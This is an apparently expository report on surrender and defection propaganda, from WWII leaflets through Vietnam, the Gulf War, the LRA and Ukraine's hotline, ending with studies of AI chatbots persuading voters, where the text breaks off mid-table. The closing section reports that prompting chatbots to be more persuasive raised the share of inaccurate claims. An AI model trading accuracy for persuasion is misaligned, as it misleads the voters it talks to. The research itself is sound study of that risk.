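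True statements could also fail because soldiers did not believe them. An early leaflet showed the real conditions in North American prison camps, including a former hotel in Canada, a camp orchestra and prisoners playing billiards. Herz's team tested it on prisoners in Italy, who were already being treated well and said they would have surrendered sooner had they known, but they refused to believe the leaflet. German soldiers laughed at the idea that prisoners in America got eggs for breakfast, and this discredited the rest of the message. The team threw the whole shipment away. Later leaflets began by admitting that being a prisoner was no fun, and ended with the line that it was better to be free than a prisoner, and better to be a prisoner than dead. Herz rated that line highly effective.

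### The safe-conduct pass

The most successful leaflet was a pass that guaranteed its bearer safe passage through Allied lines and the protection of the Geneva Convention. It looked like an official document and contained almost no argument. Herz's staff kept revising it based on what prisoners told them. By the sixth printing, they had put the German text above the English and added a note that the English was a translation, so that readers could see both armies had the same instructions. They had also added General Eisenhower's signature, and then his printed name because Germans could not read the signature. They had changed the colour from green to red, which showed up better on the ground, and made the pass valid for "one or several bearers". In one sector where the signature was missing, soldiers doubted that the pass was genuine. Elsewhere soldiers carried the pass, and in some places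 they traded Allied leaflets on a black market.

The next most successful leaflet, by Herz's account, praised the German soldier's bravery and blamed his defeat on a shortage of tanks, planes and guns. It then explained how to surrender. Soldiers were to put away their weapons, helmet and belt, raise both arms and wave a handkerchief or a leaflet. Larger groups were to come over in good order under their senior sergeant. The reverse side listed what prisoners would get, including the same food as Allied troops, hospital care, letters home and return to Germany after the war.

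Herz avoided asking anyone to desert. He reasoned that men who already wanted to desert would welcome any leaflet, while an open appeal would offend his main target, the soldier who expected defeat but would "never surrender" unless his position was hopeless. Other leaflets suggested hiding in a cellar until the Allies arrived. Hiding became a favourite method because a soldier who let himself be overrun did not have to think of himself as a deserter or get past the German military police.

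German officers responded to Allied leaflets by attacking the writers' motives rather than their claims. They stamped captured leaflets "Hostile Propaganda" and passed them round, reminded their men of 1918, and argued that an enemy who needed propaganda must be weak. They also threatened deserters' families and used the slogan "Victory or Siberia" to spread the story that the western Allies would hand prisoners over to the Russians. Herz's team decided not to deny the story, because a denial would spread it further, and instead repeated the Geneva guarantee that prisoners would go home as soon as possible after the war.

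The promise of decent treatment worked partly because German soldiers already thought of the British and Americans as law-abiding. American propagandists could not count on that belief in the Pacific. Japanese soldiers had learned that capture disgraced them and their families, and many expected the Americans to kill them, which American troops sometimes did. The psychiatrist Alexander Leighton and the anthropologist Morris Opler describe their work on this problem in *Psychiatry and Applied Anthropology in Psychological Warfare Against Japan*, which is included in Schramm's reader. Leighton's research team advised against attacking the emperor, for much the same reason that Herz avoided attacking Hitler. American leaflet writers also replaced "I surrender" on their passes with "I cease resistance", which a soldier could use with less shame. But a pass could not quickly undo years of training,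 and Japanese soldiers surrendered far less often than Germans did in the west.

### After the unit broke up

Many German soldiers read Allied leaflets but ignored their message. In Normandy, up to 90 percent of prisoners said they had read some, yet German morale there was very high. Over the rest of the western campaign, the share who said they had read them was usually between 60 and 80 percent. According to Shils and Janowitz, soldiers' response changed because the state of their units changed.

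The clearest successes came from loudspeakers. Teams drove up to troops who were cut off, described their situation, arranged for the Allied side to stop firing and explained how to surrender. During the advance to the Rhine in 1945, the psychological warfare unit of the US Fourth Armored Division reported more than 500 prisoners in four days. Aircraft dropped specially written leaflets on larger surrounded units, with less success, because those units were usually in better order and a cease-fire could not be arranged by leaflet.

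A simple model shows why the same message could fail in one place and succeed in another. Suppose a soldier tries to surrender when

$$s - f > c$$

Here $s$ is his chance of surviving if he tries to surrender, $f$ is his chance if he fights on, and $c$ is the extra chance of survival he would need to make up for the shame, the betrayal of his comrades and the danger to his family. Suppose a leaflet raises his estimate of $s$ from 0.6 to 0.9.

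| Situation | $f$ | $c$ | $s - f$ without leaflet | $s - f$ with leaflet | Surrenders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit intact, quiet sector | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | No |
| Unit intact but surrounded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |
| Unit scattered and surrounded | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Only with the leaflet |

The numbers are invented. The leaflet persuades the soldier equally well in all three rows, but it changes what he does only in the last, where he has no comrades left to let down and is likely to die if he stays.

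The Allies also tried to weaken the ties within these groups. One series of leaflets told the soldier to ask his comrade how he felt instead of taking the Allies' word, and supplied questions about families, supplies and the local fighting. The idea was that a man who found his friends as tired as he was would be more willing to stop fighting. Shils and Janowitz describe this reasoning but do not report whether the leaflets worked.

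### What prisoners could not tell the interrogators

Propagandists could rarely watch what a German unit did after leaflets fell on it. Herz lists the evidence they used instead: how many leaflets prisoners carried, what they remembered, what cooperative prisoners said about discussions behind the lines, how prisoners described their surrender, whether German propagandists copied or answered a leaflet, and accounts of morale in captured reports. This evidence was good enough for improving a leaflet. If prisoners said they couldn't read Eisenhower's signature, the obvious fix was to print his name.

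It was much worse for finding out whether leaflets caused surrenders, because nobody could interview the men who were still fighting. Let $p$ be the share of prisoners who had seen a leaflet and $q$ the share among men who had not been captured. The link between leaflets and capture is then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

Suppose 65 percent of prisoners had seen leaflets. If 65 percent of the men still fighting had seen them, the ratio is 1 and there is no link between seeing leaflets and becoming a prisoner. If only 40 percent had, the ratio is 2.8. If 80 percent had, it is below 0.5, meaning that men who had seen leaflets were less likely to become prisoners. The interrogators knew the share among prisoners, $p$, but had to guess the share among men still fighting, $q$.

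The leaflets' effect on surrender is hard to isolate because the Allies dropped them where they were also shelling, bombing and advancing, and men surrounded by tanks might have surrendered anyway. Many prisoners had been captured without choosing to surrender. Others told their captors what they thought would please them, and a man hoping for good treatment might well praise the leaflets and play down his politics. The most determined Nazis were also more likely to die fighting than to reach an interrogator.

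If prisoners flattered their captors, their answers would make leaflets look more effective than they were, which strengthens Shils and Janowitz's conclusion that leaflets had little effect. They would also make soldiers look less political than they were, which weakens the argument that ideology hardly mattered. However, more than half of the prisoners were willing to tell their captors that they trusted Hitler.

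### Comradeship or conviction

Other researchers have disputed the second conclusion for decades. Fritz (1996) traces the argument in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*. For thirty years most writers accepted that small groups explained the army's endurance. In 1978 Victor Madej argued instead that good training and organisation produced the cohesion. Elliot Chodoff proposed in 1983 that ideology brought men to the battlefield and that loyalty to comrades replaced it as their motive once fighting began.

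The historian Omer Bartov attacked the theory most directly. He argued that losses on the eastern front were so heavy that the groups soon ceased to exist, yet the army kept fighting, so the men's beliefs must have held it together. In 1941 a corporal of the 98th Infantry Division wrote that his company had lost three-quarters of its men and was down to twenty. Bartov's evidence counts against a simple version of the theory, which predicts that such a company should fall apart. But survivors and replacements can form new groups, and soldiers in Russia had other reasons to hold on, including fear of how they would be treated as prisoners. Most of the evidence in the 1948 study also came from the west, so the two accounts partly concern different fronts.

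Fritz agrees with Bartov that ideology mattered, but thinks he looked only at its hateful side. In letters and diaries, Fritz finds soldiers who believed that Hitler had made up for the defeat of 1918 and created a community without class divisions. Censors read some of this mail, and soldiers could be sentenced to death for criticising the government. But nobody made them praise it, and two specialists who read thousands of the letters found them surprisingly frank.

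Germans sent between forty and fifty billion letters to and from the front, enough to illustrate almost any view, so it is difficult to choose which to use as evidence. Several that Fritz quotes come from a published collection of letters by students who died in the war. *Psychology of "comradeship" in Hitler's armies* (2023) gives another example from the historian Thomas Kühne, in which a soldier named Kreisler wrote a letter about comradeship that could seem typical of ordinary soldiers, although he had been a paid Hitler Youth leader and volunteered at 28. Kühne also objects that primary-group theory makes the typical German soldier look innocent of Nazism by claiming that he fought only for his friends.

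In a 1946 report on the same prisoner polls, quoted in *Ideological Motivations of German Soldiers, from “Trends in Wehrmacht Morale”*, Janowitz and Murray Gurfein called the average soldier's ideology "singularly steadfast", because Hitler kept the loyalty of more than half of his army until March 1945. Two years later, Janowitz and Shils instead treated devotion to Hitler as an exception among men with little interest in politics. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether trust in Hitler counts as ideology. The two explanations are compatible, since men from the same schools and youth movement could bring Nazi ideas into the group and hold one another to them.

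After the war, a German officer wrote in *Propaganda MS #B-587*, a study for the Historical Division of the US Army's European Command, that ordinary men cared about food and a decent living and took little interest in ideologies. If true, this would help explain why promises about rations and survival succeeded, but German officers had good reason at the time to describe their army as lacking convictions.

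*Propaganda and Combat Motivation* (Barber and Miller, 2019) used records of German soldiers' combat performance rather than what soldiers said, and combined them with estimates of how much Nazi radio each man could have heard. This was a natural experiment, like the studies of radio in Germany and Rwanda. Soldiers with higher potential exposure were more likely to win decorations for valour, even after controls for their social and economic background, features of their home district such as how urban it was, and signs of how much combat they had seen.

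The result supports Fritz and Bartov, with some reservations. The study measured potential exposure to radio rather than actual listening, and no control for combat is perfect. Medals also depended on officers' recommendations, and officers may have favoured party members, whose numbers Adena and colleagues found radio had increased. Taken at face value, though, the study shows that propaganda could influence how soldiers fought when it came from their own side, at home and without competition. Allied leaflets came from the enemy and reached the same men years later, while they were under fire.

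### Mind, unit or opportunity

One small study comes close to separating the possible limits. In October 1944 interrogators questioned 150 prisoners who had fought stubbornly. Of these, 65 percent had seen Allied leaflets, and most of them said they believed what they had read. About forty explained what they meant by that:

- Five said the leaflets had helped them and their comrades to surrender.
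- Seven believed the leaflets but had been unable to do anything about it.
- Eight believed them but would never have deserted, as soldiers and decent men.
- Twenty-two said events had proved the leaflets right, but implied that this had mattered little in battle.

These men answered as prisoners and may have come to believe the leaflets only after capture. Even so, their answers suggest that few of them kept fighting because they disbelieved the leaflets. Seven lacked the opportunity, eight felt bound by duty, and the largest group seem to have learned about Germany's position from the war itself and kept fighting anyway.

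Soldiers' existing beliefs limited political persuasion. Their attachment to Nazi ideas showed no significant decline until February and March 1945, despite months of leaflets against those ideas, and attacks on Hitler may have done harm. A soldier could surrender without changing his opinion of Hitler or giving up his military pride or love of Germany, so the main obstacles for surrender leaflets were his loyalty to the men around him and the danger of crossing the lines. Better writing helped with the danger, as the repeated changes to the safe-conduct pass show, but it could do little about the loyalty and could not stop the shooting. Loudspeaker teams did well partly because they could get the Allied side to cease fire before asking soldiers to come out.

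## Surrender and defection appeals since 1945

The leaflets that worked best on German soldiers explained how to surrender safely and contained little about Hitler. American forces used the same approach in later wars and dropped far more leaflets. In Vietnam, the offer of safe surrender grew into a government programme that gave defectors a pardon, job training and sometimes land. Armies and governments have credited such appeals with hundreds of thousands of surrenders and desertions. Most of these men did leave, but soldiers also leave because they are hungry, frightened or homesick. Only one of the campaigns, a set of radio broadcasts in central Africa, allows a sound comparison with people the appeal did not reach.

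### The "open arms" programme in Vietnam

South Vietnam launched the Chieu Hoi ("open arms") programme in April 1963 to win defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. Foreign advisers suggested it, drawing on British experience in Malaya and an amnesty in the Philippines. Officials called the defectors ralliers. At reception centres, staff checked their stories, questioned them for intelligence, gave them political lectures and offered to teach them a trade. After 45 to 60 days they left with a pardon and six months' exemption from the draft. Men who brought a weapon got cash, and some got a house and land.

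Hosmer's *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars 1941-1991*, a study by the research organisation RAND, counts 7.7 billion leaflets dropped over South Vietnam in 1968 alone, along with nearly 25,000 hours of loudspeaker broadcasts from aircraft. It cites an estimate of 50 billion leaflets across the region during the whole war. The most common leaflet was again a safe-conduct pass, which defectors rated the most effective.

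*The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973), also written for RAND, is the fullest record of the results. Koch had helped to develop the programme and relied on data from people who took part in it. She counts more than 194,000 ralliers. The table gives her yearly figures where she has them.

| Year | Ralliers | Share from military units | North Vietnamese soldiers | Cost per rallier |
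|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 11,248 | – | – | $14 |
| 1964 | 5,417 | – | – | – |
| 1965 | 11,123 | 71% | – | – |
| 1966 | 20,242 | 64% | – | – |
| 1967 | 27,178 | 65% | 146 | $250 |
| 1968 | 18,171 | 69% | 284 | – |
| 1969 | 47,023 | 60% | 368 | $350 |
| 1970 | 32,703 | 52% | 245 | – |
| 1971 | 20,244 | 53% | 65 | – |

The $350 covers processing, retraining and resettlement, and apparently not the leaflets or the aircraft. At the 1969 rate, that year's ralliers cost about $16.5 million, and the American officials running the programme thought no other part of the fight against the insurgents gave better value. But $350 is the cost per man who came in, and if half of them would have gone home anyway, each extra defection cost $700.

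The number of ralliers rose and fell more with the government's fortunes than with the amount of advertising. About 1,700 people came in during May 1963, but fewer than 100 did in November, when army officers overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem. Between 1967 and 1968 the number of leaflets dropped over South Vietnam rose by a third, but the number of ralliers fell by a third because the communists' Tet Offensive made much of the country unsafe. The number of ralliers peaked in 1969, as the government moved back into the countryside and more people could reach its side.

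American advisers believed that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 ralliers were genuine. From 1967 officials also found Viet Cong agents among the ralliers, and by 1971 they saw signs of an organised plan to pass agents through the centres into local militias. Koch has no figures for the rate of infiltration, but she reports that no rallier is recorded as going back to the other side during the Tet Offensive, and that many fought to defend the centres.

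Most ralliers also held low rank. Hosmer counts 171 senior and 1,055 middle-ranking figures among the about 183,000 who had come in by May 1971. His account of their motives draws on *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966), which used interviews and the data cards of more than a thousand ralliers. They most often mentioned physical hardship, their families' need for money, fear of punishment or death, and homesickness. Surprisingly few mentioned military defeats as a reason for their own defection.

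Few North Vietnamese soldiers responded. About 1,200 defected, while perhaps 420,000 died. They served in three-man cells whose members watched one another, and many knew of families in the North who had lost food rations or jobs after a son defected. Their officers burned the leaflets and warned that the South Vietnamese would torture and kill anyone who surrendered. The warning was partly true, since South Vietnamese troops sometimes mistreated prisoners and even defectors.

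The Viet Cong lost many village guerrillas to defection. The number of Viet Cong fighters who came over in 1969 equalled a fifth of the organisation's estimated strength. Koch quotes a captured document from April 1971 in which a Viet Cong regional headquarters complained that half of the local guerrillas in some districts had joined the enemy. The headquarters had no reason to flatter the Chieu Hoi programme, though it may have exaggerated defections to excuse other failures. The claim that the programme drained the insurgency of manpower is therefore credible for the villages, but not for the regular units, which never collapsed.

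### Leaflets and bombs in the Gulf War

In early 1991 an American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait for 38 days before attacking on the ground. It also dropped 29 million leaflets. Hosmer reports that 12.4 million of them explained why and how to surrender, 6.6 million argued that Iraq was bound to lose, 4.7 million blamed Saddam Hussein for the war, and 1.9 million urged men to abandon their equipment or flee.

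Some of the leaflet drops were part of the bombing plan. The coalition warned six infantry divisions by leaflet and radio that B-52 bombers would strike them the next day, and advised the men to head for the Saudi border. After the raid, it dropped more leaflets reminding the survivors that it had kept its promise and would bomb them again. Prisoners later said they had believed the messages partly because the threats came true.

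Many Iraqi soldiers stopped fighting in the 1991 Gulf War, and both leaflets and bombing have been credited. *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom*, an article for military readers on psychological operations (PSYOP), claims that messages persuaded 44 percent of the Iraqi army to desert, more than 17,000 men to defect and more than 87,000 to surrender. The Los Angeles Times' *Bombing Caused 200,000 Iraqi Troops to Desert, U.S. Estimates* reports that General Merrill McPeak, the head of the US Air Force, said prisoners had told of being terrorised by the air attacks. The two articles seem to credit different causes for largely the same desertions.

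The main evidence for the leaflets is a survey of about 250 Iraqi prisoners. The table gives percentages.

| Medium | Came across it | Believed it | Said it influenced their surrender or desertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets | 98 | 88 | 70 |
| Radio | 58 | 46 | 34 |
| Loudspeakers | 34 | 18 | 16 |

If all these figures are shares of the whole sample, about 71 percent of the men who saw a leaflet said it had influenced them, compared with 59 percent of radio listeners and 47 percent of those who heard a loudspeaker. But these prisoners were answering their captors, as the Germans had in 1944. Hosmer adds that most came from front-line infantry divisions, where leaflets were dropped most heavily. Almost every man in the sample had seen a leaflet, so the survey has no comparison group of men who had not. A soldier who had already decided to surrender, and then picked up a pass to make it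 safer, could truthfully say that the leaflet had influenced him.

The deserters' routes are a better clue to the leaflets' effect. When the coalition named a destination, it told Iraqi soldiers to cross into Saudi Arabia. Several thousand did so before the ground war, but as many as 160,000 may have gone home instead. Leaflets could have strengthened the wish to leave among those who went home, but those men were not following the instructions.

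Hosmer still thinks the leaflets helped, mainly by reducing Iraqi soldiers' fear of how the coalition would treat prisoners. Many Iraqis kept surrender leaflets although their officers forbade it, and some reported that men caught with them were buried up to the neck in sand for an hour and then beaten. Loudspeaker appeals also led some isolated units to surrender together, including 1,405 men on Faylaka Island. A captured Iraqi brigadier ranked leaflets second only to the bombing as a threat to his troops' morale, and the evidence seems to support that ranking.

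### Why some armies collapsed and others did not

Hosmer looked for the causes of mass surrender by comparing five periods in three wars.

| Forces and period | Sustained attack | Food | Ground attack that exploited low morale | Mass surrender or desertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Koreans, September–December 1950 | Yes | Short | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese in Korea, April–June 1951 | Yes | Short | Yes | Yes |
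| Chinese and North Koreans, December 1951–July 1953 | No | Enough | No | No |
| Viet Cong and North Vietnamese, 1963–1972 | Rarely | Mostly enough | Rarely | No |
| Iraqis, January–February 1991 | Yes | Short | Yes | Yes |

High casualties alone did not produce surrenders. In the last 15 months of the Korean War, the Chinese and North Koreans lost more than 250,000 killed and wounded, but they lived in deep tunnels, had enough to eat and rarely gave up. Surrenders were not proportional to the amount of propaganda either. The estimated 50 billion leaflets used in the Vietnam War come to about 250,000 for every rallier, compared with about 330 for every Iraqi who surrendered in the Gulf War. Hosmer found that the propaganda in all three wars was competent and promised good treatment.

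This comparison shows that leaflets can't break an army by themselves, but they may still be useful. If leaflets work only on hungry men under constant attack, they would fail in Vietnam and succeed in Iraq, however many were dropped. Five periods are too few to separate the causes, since sustained attack, hunger and a timely ground offensive always occurred together. The conclusion that attacks matter more than messages suited the US Air Force, which paid for the study.

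### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

Researchers can separate the effect of an appeal from that of military pressure only if they can compare places in the same war that heard the appeal with places that didn't. Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, found such places in central Africa, where FM stations broadcast messages encouraging members of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) to defect. The LRA is a rebel group that began in northern Uganda in the 1980s and filled its ranks largely by abducting children and young people. In the 2017 version of the study, the researchers describe collecting information on these messages from stations in Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic and South Sudan.

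They divided the region into grid squares and followed each one over time. The intensity of the messaging changed between periods, and hills blocked the signal to some squares, as they had in Rwanda. The terrain matters because stations had most reason to broadcast such messages where the LRA was active, so a simple comparison could find more violence near the broadcasts and make them look harmful. Like the study of Hitler's speeches, this one compared changes over time, which removes the effects of permanent differences between squares and of anything that affected them all equally, such as an army offensive across the whole area.

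Armand and colleagues found that the broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths, violence against civilians and clashes with security forces. The strength of the results surprised them, according to the American Economic Association. Rebels can move, so a fall in violence in one square might only mean that they had gone to another. The rise in defections suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because moving camp doesn't make anyone leave the group. But in a working-paper version of *The Reach of Radio*, Armand and colleagues also report that the LRA responded to its loss of men by looting more.

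The effect also depended on the local economy. Broadcasts worked better when cotton prices were high and less well when peanut prices were high, but the researchers could not establish why. One possibility is that high cotton prices meant paid work for returning fighters, while valuable peanuts gave bands something to steal and so a reason to stay together.

This is the strongest evidence that a defection appeal can work by itself, because hunger and military pressure are unlikely to have varied with radio reception. But many LRA members had never chosen to join, so they probably needed less persuading to leave than volunteers would.

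### A surrender hotline in Ukraine

Ukraine's military intelligence service launched the "I Want to Live" project in September 2022 as a 24-hour line for Russian soldiers and their families, who can also write through Telegram. Unlike a leaflet, the project can answer questions and arrange meetings. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldiers Surrender to Ukrainian Forces in Kupiansk* describes a typical success, in which one infantryman made contact through the project's chatbot and Ukrainian troops then captured him and two others.

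The project can change more of a soldier's calculation than a leaflet can. Suppose he estimates his chance of surviving a surrender as

$$s = (1 - k)(1 - a)(1 - m)$$

where $k$ is the chance that his own side catches and kills him, $a$ is the chance that the enemy shoots him as he approaches, and $m$ is the chance that he dies in captivity. With invented values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, $s$ is 45 percent. A leaflet that promises good treatment might lower $m$ to 0.1, which raises $s$ to 58 percent. A hotline that also agrees a time and route might lower $k$ to 0.1 and $a$ to 0.05, which raises it to 77 percent.

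The project also tries to protect the soldier's family. According to *How Russian Soldiers Can Surrender and Actually Survive*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, officials make it look on paper as though he was captured in combat or against his will, so his relatives keep their state payments and avoid persecution.

Almost every figure on the results comes from Ukrainian officials, and contacts are easy to mistake for surrenders. The Kyiv Independent's *Nearly 10,000 Russian soldiers surrender via 'I Want to Live' hotline* carries a correction to its headline. Nearly 10,000 people had contacted the hotline, some of them soldiers' relatives, and nobody knew how many had surrendered. Ukrinform's *Over 40,000 Russians contact ‘I Want to Live’ project over two years* reported that the project had received 40,157 inquiries by September 2024.

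The number of surrenders is far smaller. The project's spokesman put it at more than 220 and later at more than 300, according to Bashynskyi's *More than 300 Russian soldiers surrendered by calling the hotline*. UNITED24 Media gives more than 400 after nearly three years, out of 47,000 applications, or fewer than one in a hundred. These numbers are easier to believe than large ones would be, since the project had good reason to exaggerate. They also fit the claim in Ukrinform's report that staff brought soldiers across about once every two days.

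By the end of 2025 Ukraine had captured more than 10,000 Russian soldiers, according to the project's data in CTR Center's *Over 10,000 Russian soldiers captured* (2026). The hotline therefore arranged the surrender of about 4 percent of them. The project's full effect could be larger, because soldiers who never called may have seen its videos of prisoners and become more willing to surrender. It could also be smaller, because some callers would have found another way to surrender. Ukraine usually captured 60 to 90 soldiers a week, but the number reached up to 350 in August 2024, when Ukrainian forces invaded Russia's Kursk region. That increase is more likely due to the fighting than to a sudden improvement in the messages.

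The latest official claim is that Ukraine took 858 more prisoners than Russia did in the first eight months of 2026. In Interfax-Ukraine's *I Want to Live Project* (2026), the project gives most of the credit to Ukrainian troops, who get cash rewards for taking Russians alive, and reports more than 50 million visits to its website. No outside body seems to have counted the surrenders the project caused, so its effect on the total is unknown.

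In July 2026 Ukraine also held 20 Russians who had surrendered again after a prisoner exchange, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Twenty Russian soldiers in Ukrainian captivity surrender again after prisoner exchange*. These men had already seen a Ukrainian prison camp, so they are better evidence for the effect of first-hand experience than for the effect of the project, though the Ukrainian authorities treat them as proof that the project works.

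### Afghanistan without a yardstick

*U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan* (Munoz, 2012), a RAND review of psychological operations from 2001 to 2010, found a gap between official doctrine and what units did in the field. It recommended a single strategy for psychological operations and public affairs, the branch that deals with the press. Otherwise, one office can undermine what another has told the same population.

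Much of this work aimed to get help from villagers, such as information about Taliban activity or roadside bombs. Munoz thought that partnerships with influential local people could encourage villagers to volunteer it. Unlike a defector, who can hope to escape the danger, an informer who stays in his village remains within reach of the Taliban. A respected neighbour may be better able than a foreign army to judge that risk, and more likely to be believed.

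Three years later, Munoz and Dick (2015), in *Information Operations*, were still urging the Department of Defense to carry out the 2012 recommendations, especially to establish measures of effectiveness. Without such measures, commanders cannot tell whether a campaign worked, and each unit can learn little from the last. Allied leaflet writers in 1944 had at least kept asking prisoners which parts of a leaflet they had misunderstood.

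### Leaving without converting

The campaigns that got people to surrender or defect asked for something many listeners already wanted to do, and made it safer. A guerrilla who missed his family didn't have to change his opinion of the war to go home, and neither did a teenager abducted by the LRA. Koch reports that many defectors still approved of some Viet Cong aims and expected the Viet Cong to win. Hosmer judged that the most effective leaflets in the Gulf War were those that urged soldiers to surrender and explained how, and found that invitations worked better than threats of destruction.

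Opposing commanders also acted as if the danger of leaving mattered most. The Viet Cong made defection punishable by death and offered an honour to anyone who killed a returnee, while the North Vietnamese punished defectors' families. These measures made it riskier to act on the leaflets but did not refute their claims.

This approach brought in very few senior Viet Cong. A 1966 study that Koch quotes concluded that hardship alone would not make a leader defect, because he also needed a political reason. In 1967 South Vietnam announced a policy of national reconciliation that promised defecting leaders careers to match their experience, but its officials were reluctant to reward former enemies and never applied it widely. The small number of senior defectors could be due to the weak offer or to the fact that leaders were the most committed Viet Cong.

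Even with willing listeners, an appeal's success depends on how defectors are received. In the last week of November 1964, about 4,000 Viet Cong gave themselves up in one South Vietnamese province after a propaganda campaign that nobody in the province had heard about. No food, housing or medical care was ready for them, and most had left within a week.

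## AI chatbots and voters, 2024–2026

Since 2024, researchers have had chatbots argue with voters about policies and candidates. The chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write replies from huge amounts of text, and a whole conversation costs about five cents. In experiments, one conversation has usually moved opinion by 2 to 13 points, depending on the subject and how researchers measured it, and part of the change has lasted at least a month. But researchers paid nearly all the participants. When one team advertised a political chatbot on Meta's social networks and offered a dollar for talking to it, fewer than one viewer in a hundred had a real conversation.

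### Messages, tailoring and conspiracy theories

In early tests, people only read text. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), an experiment with 25,982 participants, found that the persuasiveness of AI-written messages levels off as models get bigger. This may be because readers can be persuaded only so much, or because a short message has room for only a few arguments, which a mid-sized model can already write well.

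*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024 that compared a single message with a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to move participants away from their existing views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. The experiments had 3,681 participants, including a control group. Some people read a general argument, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their background and beliefs. A third group debated with GPT-4 over six turns. A fourth had a "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 made no arguments and asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

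Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the scale. Neither tailoring the message nor holding a conversation was clearly more persuasive than the general message, and the motivational interview was often the least persuasive. Argyle and colleagues also found that people who moved closer to their opponents' position on immigration did not come to respect those opponents more.

Conversation may matter more when people hold a specific false belief. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), found that talking to a chatbot lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. People who believe a conspiracy theory often have particular evidence in mind, and a chatbot can respond to it directly, while the writer of a leaflet has to guess what it is. Rand told *The New York Times* that people ignore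 unwelcome facts much less than is commonly thought. Coppock had argued the same from experiments with human-written messages.

### Candidates in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). The researchers told the model to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025), a newspaper report on this study and a British one, describes the models as versions of commercial systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta's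 Llama and Google's Gemini.

The conversations raised support for the candidate the chatbot argued for by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of that gain, or around one point, remained a month later. Support rose even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia summary, 2025).

The effects were larger where voters had less settled opinions. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by more than ten points on the same scale. In Canada and Poland, where the team repeated the candidate experiment around the 2025 elections, roughly one voter in ten began supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Canvassing, too, influences votes on ballot measures much more easily than votes in a presidential race. But the Canadian and Polish experiments also took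 place later, when the models may have been better.

The American figure of one in 25 is surprisingly high for an average rise of 2 to 3 points in ratings, which usually move more than votes. Some of these people may have changed their answer for other reasons, as a few do whenever people are surveyed twice.

Myers and Rosenbluth report that a conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as television ads from recent presidential elections. Dividing 3 points by the 0.8 points that the average presidential ad achieved in Swayable's 2020 tests gives about the same ratio, but the two figures come from different experiments.

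The chatbots moved people who opposed the candidate more than those who already supported them. This appears to reverse what Lazarsfeld found in Erie County, where the campaign mainly reinforced existing choices. The difference arises partly because someone who already rates a candidate at 95 can rise by only 5 points. It is probably also partly due to exposure, since voters in Erie County could skip the other side's speeches, while a Trump supporter in this experiment had to read the case for Harris before answering.

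Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect seems to have come from facts. Lin's team looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the transcripts, and supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success. The team also told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence, and in one trial persuasiveness fell by about half. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but across countries and models, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

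### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The British study was much larger and tested why some chatbots persuade better than others. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults and used 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. The models ranged from a small version of Alibaba's Qwen to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. The three studies ran between December 2024 and May 2025, according to an earlier preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). Participants were paid after two turns of conversation, but they averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

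Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the persuasive conversations moved people 9.4 points further than the control group. This is several times the effect on opinions of US presidential candidates, as one would expect if people have firmer opinions about Trump than about most of the 707 issues.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI were more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word message moved people by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, and conversations with the same models moved people by a further 2.9 and 3.6 points. (The paper calls the GPT-4o gain 41 percent, but 2.9 is 48 percent of 6.1.) These results don't necessarily contradict those of Argyle and colleagues, whose messages moved people by 2.5 to 4 points. A 50 percent gain from conversation would have been 1.3 to 2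 points, which their experiments could have missed because they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points.

The table shows how much each change to the chatbots affected persuasion, in points on the 0 to 100 scale, and accuracy, in percentage points. Accuracy is the share of claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate. In a sample the team checked, the model's ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

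| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Mixed |
| Reward model added to commercial models | +0.6 | – |
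| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 | – |
| Extra training on 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

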